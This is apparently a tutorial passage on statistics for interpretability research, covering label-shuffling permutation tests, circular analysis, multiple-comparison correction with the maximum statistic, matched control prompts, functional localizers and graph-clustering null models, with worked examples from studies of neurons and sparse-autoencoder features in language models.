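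The error can be large in language models too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the text generated from it. It calculates that treating rows as independent would inflate one of its sample sizes more than a hundredfold. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushed p-values far below 0.05.

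When labels vary within groups of related observations, the researcher can shuffle them inside each group, which Winkler and colleagues call within-block exchangeability. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) groups examples by scenario and randomly swaps the four labels separately within each one. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) labels attention heads instead of prompts. Heads in one layer share their inputs, so the study shuffles the labels "retrieval" and "non-retrieval" only among heads of the same layer.

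### Ten texts in two OPT models

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 study on the forum LessWrong, is a good worked example because it has few texts and no significance test. The researchers examined two open models from Meta, OPT-125M (12 layers) and OPT-2.7B (32 layers), looking for parts that handle particular kinds of text. They used ten texts: four articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. They cut each text to 512 tokens and took the vectors at ten positions (475, 479 and so on up to 511), which gave 100 vectors per layer. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

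In the first layer of OPT-125M, the attention outputs were similar for nearly all tokens. This similarity faded in the middle layers. Towards the last layers, the outputs became similar for some texts of the same kind, notably the machine-learning papers and the two pieces of Linux kernel code, but the Vox articles showed little similarity to each other. The larger model behaved broadly the same way. The researchers found no strong evidence for or against modularity, and said that simpler mechanisms might explain the patterns, such as induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text.

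A permutation test of these data needs a single statistic. One option is to average the 100 cosine similarities between texts i and j into one number, s_ij, and compute

$$T = \text{mean } s_{ij} \text{ within categories} - \text{mean } s_{ij} \text{ between categories}.$$

The ten texts form 45 pairs, 12 within a category and 33 between categories. There are 10!/(4! 3! 3!) = 4,200 ways to label the texts. But T doesn't depend on the category names, so swapping the labels "paper" and "code" doesn't change it, and there are only 2,100 distinct groupings. A computer can check them all in moments. If the true grouping had the highest T, the p-value would be 1/2,100, or about 0.0005, the smallest possible in this test.

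Even this limit is slightly optimistic, because the two Linux files share a source. Averaging them into one unit leaves nine units, with 1,260 possible groupings and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.0008. The researchers also looked at two kinds of output in all 44 layers, which gives 88 sets of similarities and, dividing 0.05 by 88, a threshold of 0.00057. No layer could meet that threshold with nine units, and a layer could meet it with ten only if the true grouping ranked first.

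Shuffling the 100 token vectors instead would produce more than 10⁴⁵ labellings and badly overstate the evidence. Suppose that two tokens always have a similarity of 0.5 if they come from the same text and 0.1 if they don't, so category has no effect. The researcher compares token pairs with the same label to pairs with different labels. Of the 1,650 pairs with the same label, 450 join tokens from the same text, so the average similarity is 0.209 within categories and 0.1 between them. In nearly every token shuffle, this difference of 0.109 almost vanishes because the labels split up the texts. The observed difference is more than 20 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. Shuffling whole texts gives 0.109 every time, and therefore a p-value of 1.

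T leaves out pairs from the same text, which removes this bias but not the excess confidence. If two texts happen to be alike, they contribute 100 similar token pairs, and a token shuffle treats those pairs as independent.

A test on a handful of texts can also miss a real effect. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tests whether short stories about the same emotion are more similar than stories about different emotions, using 12 stories per emotion. In its simulations, the test had only a 20–40% chance of detecting most effects of the observed size, and none of the paper's 48 tests passed correction for multiple testing. Stories about grief had uncorrected p-values below 0.01 in two models, which the paper calls notable. This is weak evidence, because if the 48 tests were independent and there were no effects, at least two p-values below 0.01 would occur about 8% of the time.

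### Circular analysis

The most striking figure in the OPT study shows that the values of dimension 13 in OPT-2.7B, the larger model, clearly separate the three kinds of text. The researchers had looked at a few dimensions and found this one promising. But the model has more than two thousand dimensions. Even if none of them were related to the categories, we would expect about one per layer to separate the ten texts better under the true grouping than under any of the 2,099 others.

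Circular analysis, or double dipping, means choosing a unit because it fits a hypothesis and then using the same data to show that it fits. It can make noise look like a real effect. Suppose a layer has 14,336 neurons whose values on each prompt are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher records them on 40 legal prompts and 40 recipes, then selects the 143 neurons (1%) whose mean values on the legal prompts most exceed their mean values on the recipes. The difference in these data averages 0.60 standard deviations across the selected neurons, but the expected difference on new prompts is zero.

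Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, used real brain scans to demonstrate the problem. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select the voxels (small blocks of brain volume) that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on one half of the data and tested it on the other. It identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, they got equivalent results. After they corrected the selection, accuracy on the real scans fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object. They also surveyed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, though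 they did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong.

Circularity also distorts real effects. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by how much more they responded to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. A false difference between A and B was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 runs. Similarly, neurons selected for preferring law to recipes will tend to seem to prefer law to medicine, even if they respond equally to both.

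Selection can be circular even when it doesn't use the topic labels directly. Suppose a researcher has many more legal prompts than recipe prompts, and keeps the neurons with the highest sum of average activation on law and average activation on recipes. The recipe average is noisier, so the selection favours neurons whose recipe average is too high by chance, and the chosen group will appear to respond more strongly to recipes. Using equal numbers of prompts largely prevents this. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives another example, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before an intervention. The neurons that started low then seem to become more active, which can happen by chance alone.

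### Held-out prompts and repeated selection

The simplest remedy is to choose neurons on one set of documents and measure their selectivity on another. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) do this for neurons that contribute more to true answers than to false ones, selecting candidates on half of their questions and running significance tests on the other half. However, they also tuned a selection threshold by hand for each model, partly by how much suppressing the neurons hurt performance. Splitting the questions corrects for this only if the tuning also stays within the first half. They report that suppressing the neurons also lowers accuracy on other question sets, which is better evidence because they did not select the neurons on those questions.

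Holding out half of the prompts leaves fewer for selecting neurons and fewer for testing them. Cross-validation uses the prompts more efficiently by dividing the documents into several parts and holding out each in turn, but the researcher has to select the neurons again each time, using only the other parts.

The other remedy is to repeat the selection inside every shuffle, as step 4 requires. In the noise example, if the researcher keeps her 143 neurons fixed and shuffles only the labels, the shuffled preferences will average about zero, and the value of 0.60 under the true labels will lie roughly eight standard deviations above that average. If she selects a new group of 143 for each shuffle, the shuffled preferences will also be about 0.60, and the apparent discovery disappears. Repeating the selection makes the p-value valid, but 0.60 is still a misleading effect size. She should report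 the difference from the average shuffle, or measure the effect on held-out prompts.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) ran both kinds of shuffle on real activations. It built a direction from small-scale to large-scale social roles, using 75 roles at five levels. Shuffling the levels while holding the direction fixed gave strong evidence that the roles were in order along it. Rebuilding the direction after each shuffle gave weaker evidence for that order. The paper reports both results and describes the stronger one as conditional on the direction already found.

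The same rule applies to any setting the researcher chooses using the labels. In one test, *Same Evidence, Different Target* used the labels to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in its classifier, and made this choice again for each of 1,000 shuffles.

### Testing every neuron at once

A researcher can avoid selection by testing every neuron and reporting all the results, but at a threshold of 0.05, about 23,000 of Mistral-7B's 458,752 MLP neurons would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00000011. Obtaining a p-value that small requires about 9.2 million shuffles, or 4.2 trillion neuron statistics. It also requires at least 13 prompts for each of two topics, so that 9.2 million different labellings exist.

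Li and colleagues combined the Bonferroni correction with ordinary t-tests, which need no shuffles. But their p-values then come from a formula for the extreme tail of a distribution, where small departures from the formula's assumptions matter most.

The maximum statistic needs far fewer shuffles. In each shuffle, the researcher computes the selectivity of every neuron and keeps only the highest value in the whole network. A neuron's corrected p-value is then

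$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles whose maximum is at least } t_i\}}{1 + B},$$

where t_i is the neuron's selectivity under the true labels.

Suppose one neuron has a t-value of 7 and another has 4.9. In 999 shuffles, the largest t-value among all neurons never reaches 7 but reaches 4.9 in 197 shuffles. The corrected p-values are 1/1,000 and 198/1,000. The second neuron is not significant after correction, although its uncorrected p-value would be about one in two million. With so many neurons, a t-value of 4.9 often appears somewhere in the network by chance.

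The method works because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* notes, at least one test gives a false positive exactly when the highest value exceeds the threshold. A threshold that the maximum exceeds in only 5% of shuffles therefore limits the chance of any false positive to about 5%. For 458,752 independent neurons with normally distributed statistics, this threshold would be about 5.2, almost the same as Bonferroni's. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the threshold. Shuffling the labels of whole prompts preserves these correlations, whereas the Bonferroni correction does not account for them. Brain-imaging researchers, who may test 100,000 voxels at once, began using permutation tests for this purpose in the 1990s, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a widely used introduction.

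The statistic has to be on a comparable scale for every neuron. If the researcher uses the raw difference between topic averages, the few neurons with the largest activations will produce nearly every maximum, and a neuron with smaller activations will have little chance of passing, even if its activations differ consistently between topics. Winkler and colleagues recommend a statistic such as t, which divides the difference by its estimated standard error.

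Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied the maximum statistic to a language model. They collected 100 answers to each of 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, and 20 practical requests, such as recipes. In each of 200 shuffles, they redistributed the answers among groups of the original sizes and recorded the largest difference in average activation across all the autoencoder's features. They used raw differences because their standardised score was too sensitive to noise. The larger problem is that they shuffled individual answers, although answers to the same question are not exchangeable with answers to other questions. They could have shuffled whole questions instead, since there are about 138 billion ways to split 40 questions into two groups of 20.

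### Why an untrained network can pass

The main limit of label shuffling is that it can reject the null hypothesis in a network that has learned nothing. Texts on different topics use different words, which produce different activations even in an untrained transformer. The null hypothesis that activations are independent of topic is therefore false, and given enough prompts, a test whose statistic responds to the difference will reject it. Rejection alone therefore cannot show that a trained network has learned modules.

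The argument can fail in two ways. If the researcher has matched the words in the prompts, vocabulary may no longer predict the topic. The statistic may also not depend on the labels. For example, modularity Q computed from correlations between neurons has the same value after every shuffle, so a label shuffle cannot test it.

Selectivity responds to vocabulary, and in an untrained network the effect can be large enough to pass a test corrected for multiple comparisons. In the earlier example of the word "court", some neurons in a random layer averaged 0.45 on legal text and 0.40 on recipes. If the researcher uses 50 prompts of 500 tokens on each topic, and the tokens behave independently, this difference is about nine standard errors, well above the threshold of about 5.2 after correcting for all the neurons in Mistral-7B. The test would correctly detect that these neurons' activity depends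 on the topic, although they have learned nothing about law.

Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the activations contain information about the topic, but not that the network learned this information, stores it in a separate group of neurons or uses it. In the study by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, one group consists of answers to introspective questions that contain certain nouns, and the other of answers to practical requests without them. The activations of any network that responds to words would contain information about those labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen test their causal claims by changing the activations rather than relying on the shuffles.

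*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same limit for models of brain recordings. One of its classifiers scored 0.836 at separating patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and averaged 0.503 over 100 shuffles of the participants' labels. The study concludes that the score depends on the labels, but warns that this does not rule out confounding. If the patients' recordings also differed in some way unrelated to the disease, the true labels would still give a higher score than the shuffled ones.

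A researcher who knows about such a difference can sometimes remove it by restricting the shuffle. If her legal texts and recipes both come from books and websites, she can shuffle labels separately within each source, so that every shuffle keeps the real proportion of books in each topic. Restricting the shuffle changed the result in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), which tests whether several measures of a model's internals predict the transfer scores of 21 models. One measure, ANC, had a rank correlation of 0.839 with those scores, with a p-value of 0.0001 when the scores were shuffled across all models. When they were shuffled only within model families, the p-value rose to 0.405. The correlation therefore came mostly from differences between families, though with so few models per family the restricted test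 may also have missed a modest effect.

A restricted shuffle controls only for the differences that the researcher has thought of, so it helps to test an untrained network as well. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, used both controls to test whether models trained only on images place pictures of related words close together. They shuffled category labels among words of similar length, and used an untrained vision transformer to measure what the shapes of the words could explain. For nouns in six categories, they measured the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to its own category. Random labels would give about 0.16. The untrained network scored 0.183 and the largest trained model, DINOv3-7B, scored 0.308, so the shapes of the words explain little of its result.

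## Matched control prompts

A restricted shuffle only helps with properties that vary within each topic. If nearly all of a researcher's physics texts contain equations and none of her recipes do, shuffling the topic labels within each format changes almost none of them, so she has to change the prompts instead. Matched control prompts differ from the test prompts in topic but match them in other named properties, such as length or format. If a neuron still responds more to the test prompts, those properties can't be the reason.

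Comparing a prompt with its matched control keeps the trained network and the properties chosen for matching the same, and removes the topic. The prompts may still differ in other properties. The comparison also doesn't show that training produced the response, because even an untrained network responds to vocabulary.

### Properties that travel with a topic

| Property | How it can pass for a topic | How to match it |
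|---|---|---|
| Length | A neuron's maximum over a long text tends to be higher than over a short one | Cut all prompts to the same number of tokens |
| Token frequency | Some neurons may respond to rare tokens, which are more common in technical subjects | Choose prompts whose tokens are equally common in a large reference corpus |
| Shared vocabulary | Algebra and geometry prompts both contain "prove" | Use the same words in text on another subject |
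| Format | Equations, lists and headings are more common in some subjects | Write every topic in every format |
| Source corpus | All the legal texts may come from one website with its own boilerplate | Take every topic from every source |
| Position | Later tokens have more preceding text to draw on | Compare activations at the same positions |
| Predictability | A neuron may track how confident the model is | Choose prompts that the model finds equally predictable |

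Predictability is the only one of these that depends on the model. The usual measure is average surprisal,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token t_i before seeing it. If statutes repeat stock phrases, their average surprisal will be low, and a neuron that fires when the model is confident will look like a law neuron. Prompts that match on surprisal for one model may not match for another, so the researcher has to check them again for each model she tests.

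### Minimal pairs, scrambled text and crossed designs

A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ in one place. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are" and "is". Length, format and nearly all the vocabulary stay the same. Changing one word can sometimes change the topic too. "She took the case to the judge" is about law, and "She took the case to the car" is probably about luggage. For a permutation test, the researcher either swaps or keeps the labels within each pair, so ten pairs allow 1,024 arrangements.

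Scrambling a text's word order keeps its vocabulary but destroys most of its meaning. A neuron that responds as strongly to a scrambled statute as to the original is responding to the individual words. If its response falls, the cause is less clear, because scrambling also makes the text much harder to predict.

Another design holds the topic constant and varies the format, for example by writing the same theorem in symbols and in prose. A neuron for the topic should respond to both versions. The most informative design varies both topic and format, so that every topic appears in every format.

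### A physics neuron that responds to LaTeX

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that averages 1.85 on physics texts and 0.475 on recipes. She also notices that 90% of the physics texts contain LaTeX, the code in which scientists typeset equations, and only 5% of the recipes do. So she writes new prompts of four kinds. Half of the physics prompts use LaTeX and the other half put the equations into words ("half the mass times the square of the speed"). Half of the recipes give their quantities in LaTeX (`\frac{3}{4}` cup of flour) and the others write them out. The neuron's average activations, invented for this example, are:

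| | LaTeX | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Recipes | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Changing the topic from recipes to physics raises the activation by 0.1 in either format. Changing the format from plain words to LaTeX raises it by 1.5 in either topic. These two effects fully account for the original gap between physics and recipes:

$$0.1 + 1.5 \times (0.90 - 0.05) = 1.375 = 1.85 - 0.475.$$

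About 93% of the gap therefore comes from LaTeX. A label shuffle on the original texts would not have revealed this.

Crossing the two properties also shows whether they interact. Suppose a second neuron averages 2.0 on physics prompts with LaTeX and 0.4 on the other three kinds of prompt. Its topic effect averaged over formats and its format effect averaged over topics are both 0.8. Neither effect describes the neuron well, because its activation rises only when a prompt combines physics with LaTeX. The interaction, which is the effect of LaTeX in physics minus its effect in recipes, is 1.6 for this neuron and zero for the first.

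### Reasoning features and the word "wait"

The same problem arises with real features. When models reason step by step, they often write words such as "wait" and "but", so a sparse autoencoder latent that detects those words will be more active on reasoning than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each combination, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning and non-reasoning text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into the non-reasoning text. This alone activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

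For the rest, they had a language model look for counterexamples by writing non-reasoning text that activated the latents and paraphrasing reasoning text to lower the activation without changing the meaning. No latent passed all the tests. The standard is severe because the researchers classified each latent by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, and a determined search might find counterexamples even to a good topic feature. Their results show that the usual contrast between reasoning and other text mostly finds cues, but the model may still have mechanisms for reasoning that no single latent captures.

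Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders might favour cues. In their simplified model, an activation vector is the sum of a fixed cue direction and a reasoning component that varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. Suppose both have length 1 and the reasoning component spreads over 100 directions, so that it measures only about 0.1 along each. Training penalises every active latent, so the autoencoder zeroes out values below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but the reasoning component keeps less than 0.1% of its energy. Training a real autoencoder is more complicated, and the researchers present the model only as motivation for their tests.

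### Surface form and topic in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a study on the forum LessWrong, holds the content of a text roughly constant and varies its form. Its 688 texts form 241 matched sets in seven categories. Most sets have three versions, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight", while the Python sets have only code and pseudocode. The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Gemma 2 9B, and recorded the latents of existing sparse autoencoders at four layers in each model.

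For each form of each category, the author picked five specialist latents, the ones that most often reached an activation of 5 on texts of that form compared with texts from other categories. Other forms of the same category did not count against a latent, so a general maths latent could rank highly for all three forms of maths. The author then compared the lists for each pair of forms using the Jaccard index, the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

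The average Jaccard index was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma. Two lists of five latents have an index of 0.11 if they share one latent and 0.25 if they share two, so both averages correspond to between one and two shared latents. Of the 19 pairs, six in GPT-2 and seven in Gemma shared none. The author concludes that specialist latents mainly detect syntax (surface form), because a perfect detector of meaning would score 1.0.

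But 1.0 is a poor baseline, and the study has no chance level for the overlaps. Two random lists of five from GPT-2's 24,576 latents would have an expected index of about 0.0001. The observed overlap is more than a thousand times that, but chance is too weak a baseline here for the same reasons as with random lists of neurons. Splitting the texts of one form into two halves and choosing specialists from each would give a useful upper limit. With so few texts, even those lists might differ considerably. If their index were 0.3, for example, the observed index of 0.151 between forms would look like substantial sharing.

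The categories are also a problem, because only 7 of the 19 pairs come from subjects (simple maths, complex maths and Python). The other 12 come from non-English text and from three styles: social, formal and conversational. One "formal" set pairs "The phenomenon was observed under controlled laboratory conditions" with the plain version "We saw this happen in the lab". A latent for formal style should fire on the first but not on the second, so low overlap on such a pair is no evidence against topic features.

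When the author compared all the latents instead of five specialists, texts from the same category were more alike than texts from different categories. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.503 for different forms of one category and 0.137 for texts from different categories. The gap was smaller in Gemma, at 0.825 and 0.695. (Elsewhere the article gives 0.93 and 0.80, with nearly the same gap.) The author interprets this as clustering by meaning, but many of the matched texts, such as "omg thats so funny" and "That's very funny", share words, which would also make them more similar.

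Serbian provides a better way to separate the two, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, translated 30 sets of English sentences into Serbian, wrote them in both scripts, and compared the active latents at the last token in five Gemma 3 models. The two scripts share no tokens, according to the paper. The average Jaccard indices were:

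| Comparison | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The overlap of 0.28 between unrelated sentences is a good baseline because it includes latents that are active on any Serbian text. The same sentence in the other script scored well above this baseline, and so did a paraphrase in the other script, so shared tokens can't explain all the overlap. The model may have learned which Latin and Cyrillic spellings are the same word, but this would explain the overlap between paraphrases only where they keep some of the same words.

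These results are compatible with the LessWrong study because Karne counted every active latent, while the specialist lists contained only the five most selective. A network could represent a sentence's meaning with many latents and still have a few that respond to its form. This is a problem for claims about topic modules, because researchers who look for the most selective units may mostly find units that respond to form.

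### One BERT neuron in several corpora

Source corpus is an easy confound to overlook, because a researcher who uses only one corpus cannot see its effect. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences among Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, they were about events on particular dates. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Each corpus alone suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

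To check that the patterns were not imagined, the researchers had two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Across four corpora, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Sets that strongly activated random directions in the activation space had patterns about as often as the neurons' sets did (27 of 33), so finding a pattern among a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is special.

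Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the geometry of the activations. Each corpus occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, but the furthest sentences in another corpus are in a different part of the space. The paper distinguishes concept directions that work only within one corpus from global ones that work across all corpora, and finds evidence of both.

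A topic claim should therefore hold in every corpus that contains the topic. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) includes a partial check of this kind for neurons that predict a particular next token. The most activating prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, but most of them could still have come from one. Selecting the top prompts separately in each part would be stricter.

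### Functional localizers

Neuroscientists use matched controls to locate brain regions such as the language network. They scan each person reading sentences and reading lists of non-words, then keep the areas that respond more to the sentences. This procedure is called a localizer.

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. The units were the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, 131,072 in total for Llama-3-8B. The researchers ranked the units by a t-statistic comparing the size of their activations in the two conditions, and called the top 1% or less the language units.

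The researchers then ablated these units in ten models. Ablating 0.125% of all units substantially lowered scores on language tests (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations), whereas ablating the same number of random units had little effect (0.1). After losing the top 1% of units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". This is strong evidence that the units matter to these models. However, it is only half of a double dissociation, because a model that cannot process language also fails every other task posed in words, as the researchers acknowledge.

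Non-words match sentences in number and general appearance, but they differ in many other ways. A tokenizer usually breaks them into more pieces, the pieces form unfamiliar combinations, and the model finds them hard to predict. AlKhamissi and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by testing the units on new material:

- ordinary sentences
- scrambled sentences, which have real words but no syntax
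- "Jabberwocky" sentences, which have syntax but made-up content words
- scrambled Jabberwocky, which has neither
- equations, C++ code and random characters, with the same number of tokens

The units responded most to ordinary sentences, and their responses to the first four conditions resembled those of the human language network. Random units had a different profile. The comparison with code and equations shows that the units do not respond equally to all structured text. But ordinary sentences are also the most predictable of the first four conditions, and scrambled Jabberwocky is probably the least, so the units might partly respond to predictability. One could test this by repeating a string of non-words several times. Transformers usually learn to predict the repeats, so a unit that responded to predictability would become more active even though the text was not language.

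Whether sensitivity to predictability is a confound depends on the claim. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) notes that the human language network is itself sensitive to how surprising a word is after the few words before it. The same sensitivity in a model's units is therefore some evidence that they resemble that network, but it is an alternative explanation if the claim is that they handle grammar.

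Hanna and colleagues dispute the lesion result for a different reason. They suggest that the localizer may have picked out outlier units, and that setting these to zero did damage unrelated to language. Transformers have a few such units, with activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and slight changes to them can ruin a model's performance. The objection is plausible, but large activations alone would not get a unit selected, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged. Some outliers might still be selected, and a random sample of units would seldom include them, so a fair lesion control would use random units with activations of similar size.

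One study used minimal pairs to find circuits for ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small set of connections that preserves the model's performance on a task when everything else is corrupted. If models had a single language network, circuits for grammatical tasks should share many connections. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two such circuits, and 0.11 between a circuit for a grammatical task and one for a task such as recalling capitals. However, circuits for grammatical tasks performed better on other grammatical tasks than on the rest, so the evidence is mixed.

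The close matching may have lowered the overlap. The method scores a connection by how much the activation feeding it changes between the two prompts. A connection that receives the same activation for "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" scores zero, even if it is essential to reading English. Close matching can therefore remove part of the function being studied, although a loose control such as non-words lets in confounds.

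*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) combines the two approaches by using the localizer with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. According to its title, different kinds of agreement share units. An ungrammatical word is also unexpected, so some of these units may respond to any surprising word. Grammatical sentences with an equally surprising word ("The keys on the cabinet are furious") would help separate responses to agreement from responses to surprise.

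Localizers for reasoning and social understanding have been less reliable. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, and its localizer has an unusually good control. The test stories describe a person with an outdated belief, and the control stories describe a photograph or map with outdated content. Both sets involve a false representation, but only in the test stories is it in someone's mind. The localizer for mathematical reasoning contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues found signs of specialised units in only four of ten models for theory of mind and three of ten for mathematics.

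*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating random units on any of six benchmarks. On one set of maths problems, ablating the least active units lowered accuracy significantly more. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the maths units lowered accuracy more than ablating the theory-of-mind units.

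Part of the problem may be that the theory-of-mind localizer has only ten stories of each kind. The method always selects the top 1% of units, whether or not the model has any specialised ones. If no unit in an 8-billion-parameter model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1,300 of its 131,072 units would still have a t-statistic above 2.55 by chance, and the method would select roughly those.

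Using several localizers for one function helps because each has different confounds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), which applies localizers to theory of mind and to understanding implied meanings, notes that neuroscientists have also found the human theory-of-mind region with economic games and stories about moral intent. A unit selected by all of these localizers is unlikely to be responding to a quirk of the photograph stories.

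Even with well-chosen prompts, the result can depend on how the researcher ranks units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) located units for Chinese and for English in 17 models, ranking them by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates each unit's effect on the output. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English units hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only 5. The study also ranked units by activation size in 9 models, and each effect appeared in 7 of them.

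### When matching upsets another property

Matching prompts on one property can make them differ more on another, which is a common objection to matching. Suppose a researcher cuts legal opinions to 200 tokens to match the length of her recipes. The recipes are complete, but only the openings of the opinions remain, and these are mostly names and dates. If she then picks recipes with many rare words to match token frequency, she might end up with recipes with passages on the chemistry of baking. The language localizer matches prompts on number of words, but they probably still differ in number of tokens.

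She can reduce the problem by measuring every property in the table again after matching and reporting the differences that remain. She can also use several control sets with different faults. If the neuron responds more strongly to legal text than to each of three controls (complete short recipes, the openings of cookery articles and transcripts of cooking programmes), then truncation alone can't explain the preference. She can also fit a regression that predicts activation from topic, length, frequency and surprisal together, but this works only if the topics overlap in those properties. If every physics text in the sample uses LaTeX, no statistical adjustment can show how a neuron would respond to plain-language physics.

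### Whether a topic is more than its vocabulary

The other, more fundamental objection is that legal text may just be text that contains words like "court", "plaintiff" and "statute". Controlling for vocabulary would then remove the topic itself, and no neuron could pass.

For some topics this may be nearly true, but researchers can still test, among other things, whether a neuron has learned that the words belong together. They can divide the legal vocabulary in half, choose neurons using texts that contain only the first half, and test them on texts that contain only the second. In an untrained network with random embeddings, a neuron's response to "court" does not predict its response to "plaintiff", so a preference that carries over is evidence of learning. For this test to work, the two sets of texts must not share other words or a format that the comparison texts lack.

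Another test uses ambiguous words. "Court" and "appeal" occur in writing about tennis and charity as well as law, and a neuron for law should distinguish these uses. The researcher can go further and measure the response to words that have no topic. She puts the sentence "Nobody had expected it to take so long" after 200 tokens about a trial or 200 tokens about a stew, and compares the activations on that sentence alone. Its words and positions are identical in both prompts, so any difference comes from the earlier text. Even attention heads with random weights carry some of that text forward, so she would also need to check that the difference is larger than in untrained networks.

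## Null models for clusters in neuron graphs

The tests so far start from a topic the researcher has chosen. She can also look for modules without choosing a topic, by treating the network as a graph and having an algorithm divide it into groups. The algorithm returns groups for any graph, including a random one, so she needs to know how well separated the groups would be if the network had no modules. Since a label shuffle can't test such groups, she has to randomise the graph or the data she built it from.

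### Turning neurons into a graph

The nodes are usually neurons, and the edges can come from weights or activations. In a simple feed-forward network, each weight joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its absolute value can be the strength of the edge between them. Dropping the sign loses information. In the invented network for cooking and law, it would hide the two groups of selective neurons.

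In a transformer, MLP neurons in different layers connect through the residual stream, not through a single weight. Each neuron adds a vector to the stream, and later neurons read from it. A researcher can measure the direct path between two neurons by taking the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. This measure excludes anything the attention heads do along the way.

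To build a graph of activations, a researcher records every neuron's activation on many prompts and uses the correlation between two neurons as the strength of their edge. This graph depends on both the prompts and the network. A neuron that responds to equations and one that responds to code may both be inactive on recipes, so adding recipes to the prompts raises their correlation.

### N-cut and modularity Q

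Let A_ij be the strength of the edge between nodes i and j, k_i the total strength of the edges at node i, and 2m the sum of all the k_i. One measure of how well the groups X₁ to X_g separate is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{r=1}^{g} \frac{\text{edge weight between } X_r \text{ and the rest of the graph}}{\text{sum of } k_i \text{ over the nodes in } X_r}.$$

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's edge weight that leads outside the group. A low n-cut therefore means that the groups are well separated.

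Modularity Q is high when the groups are well separated:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j),$$

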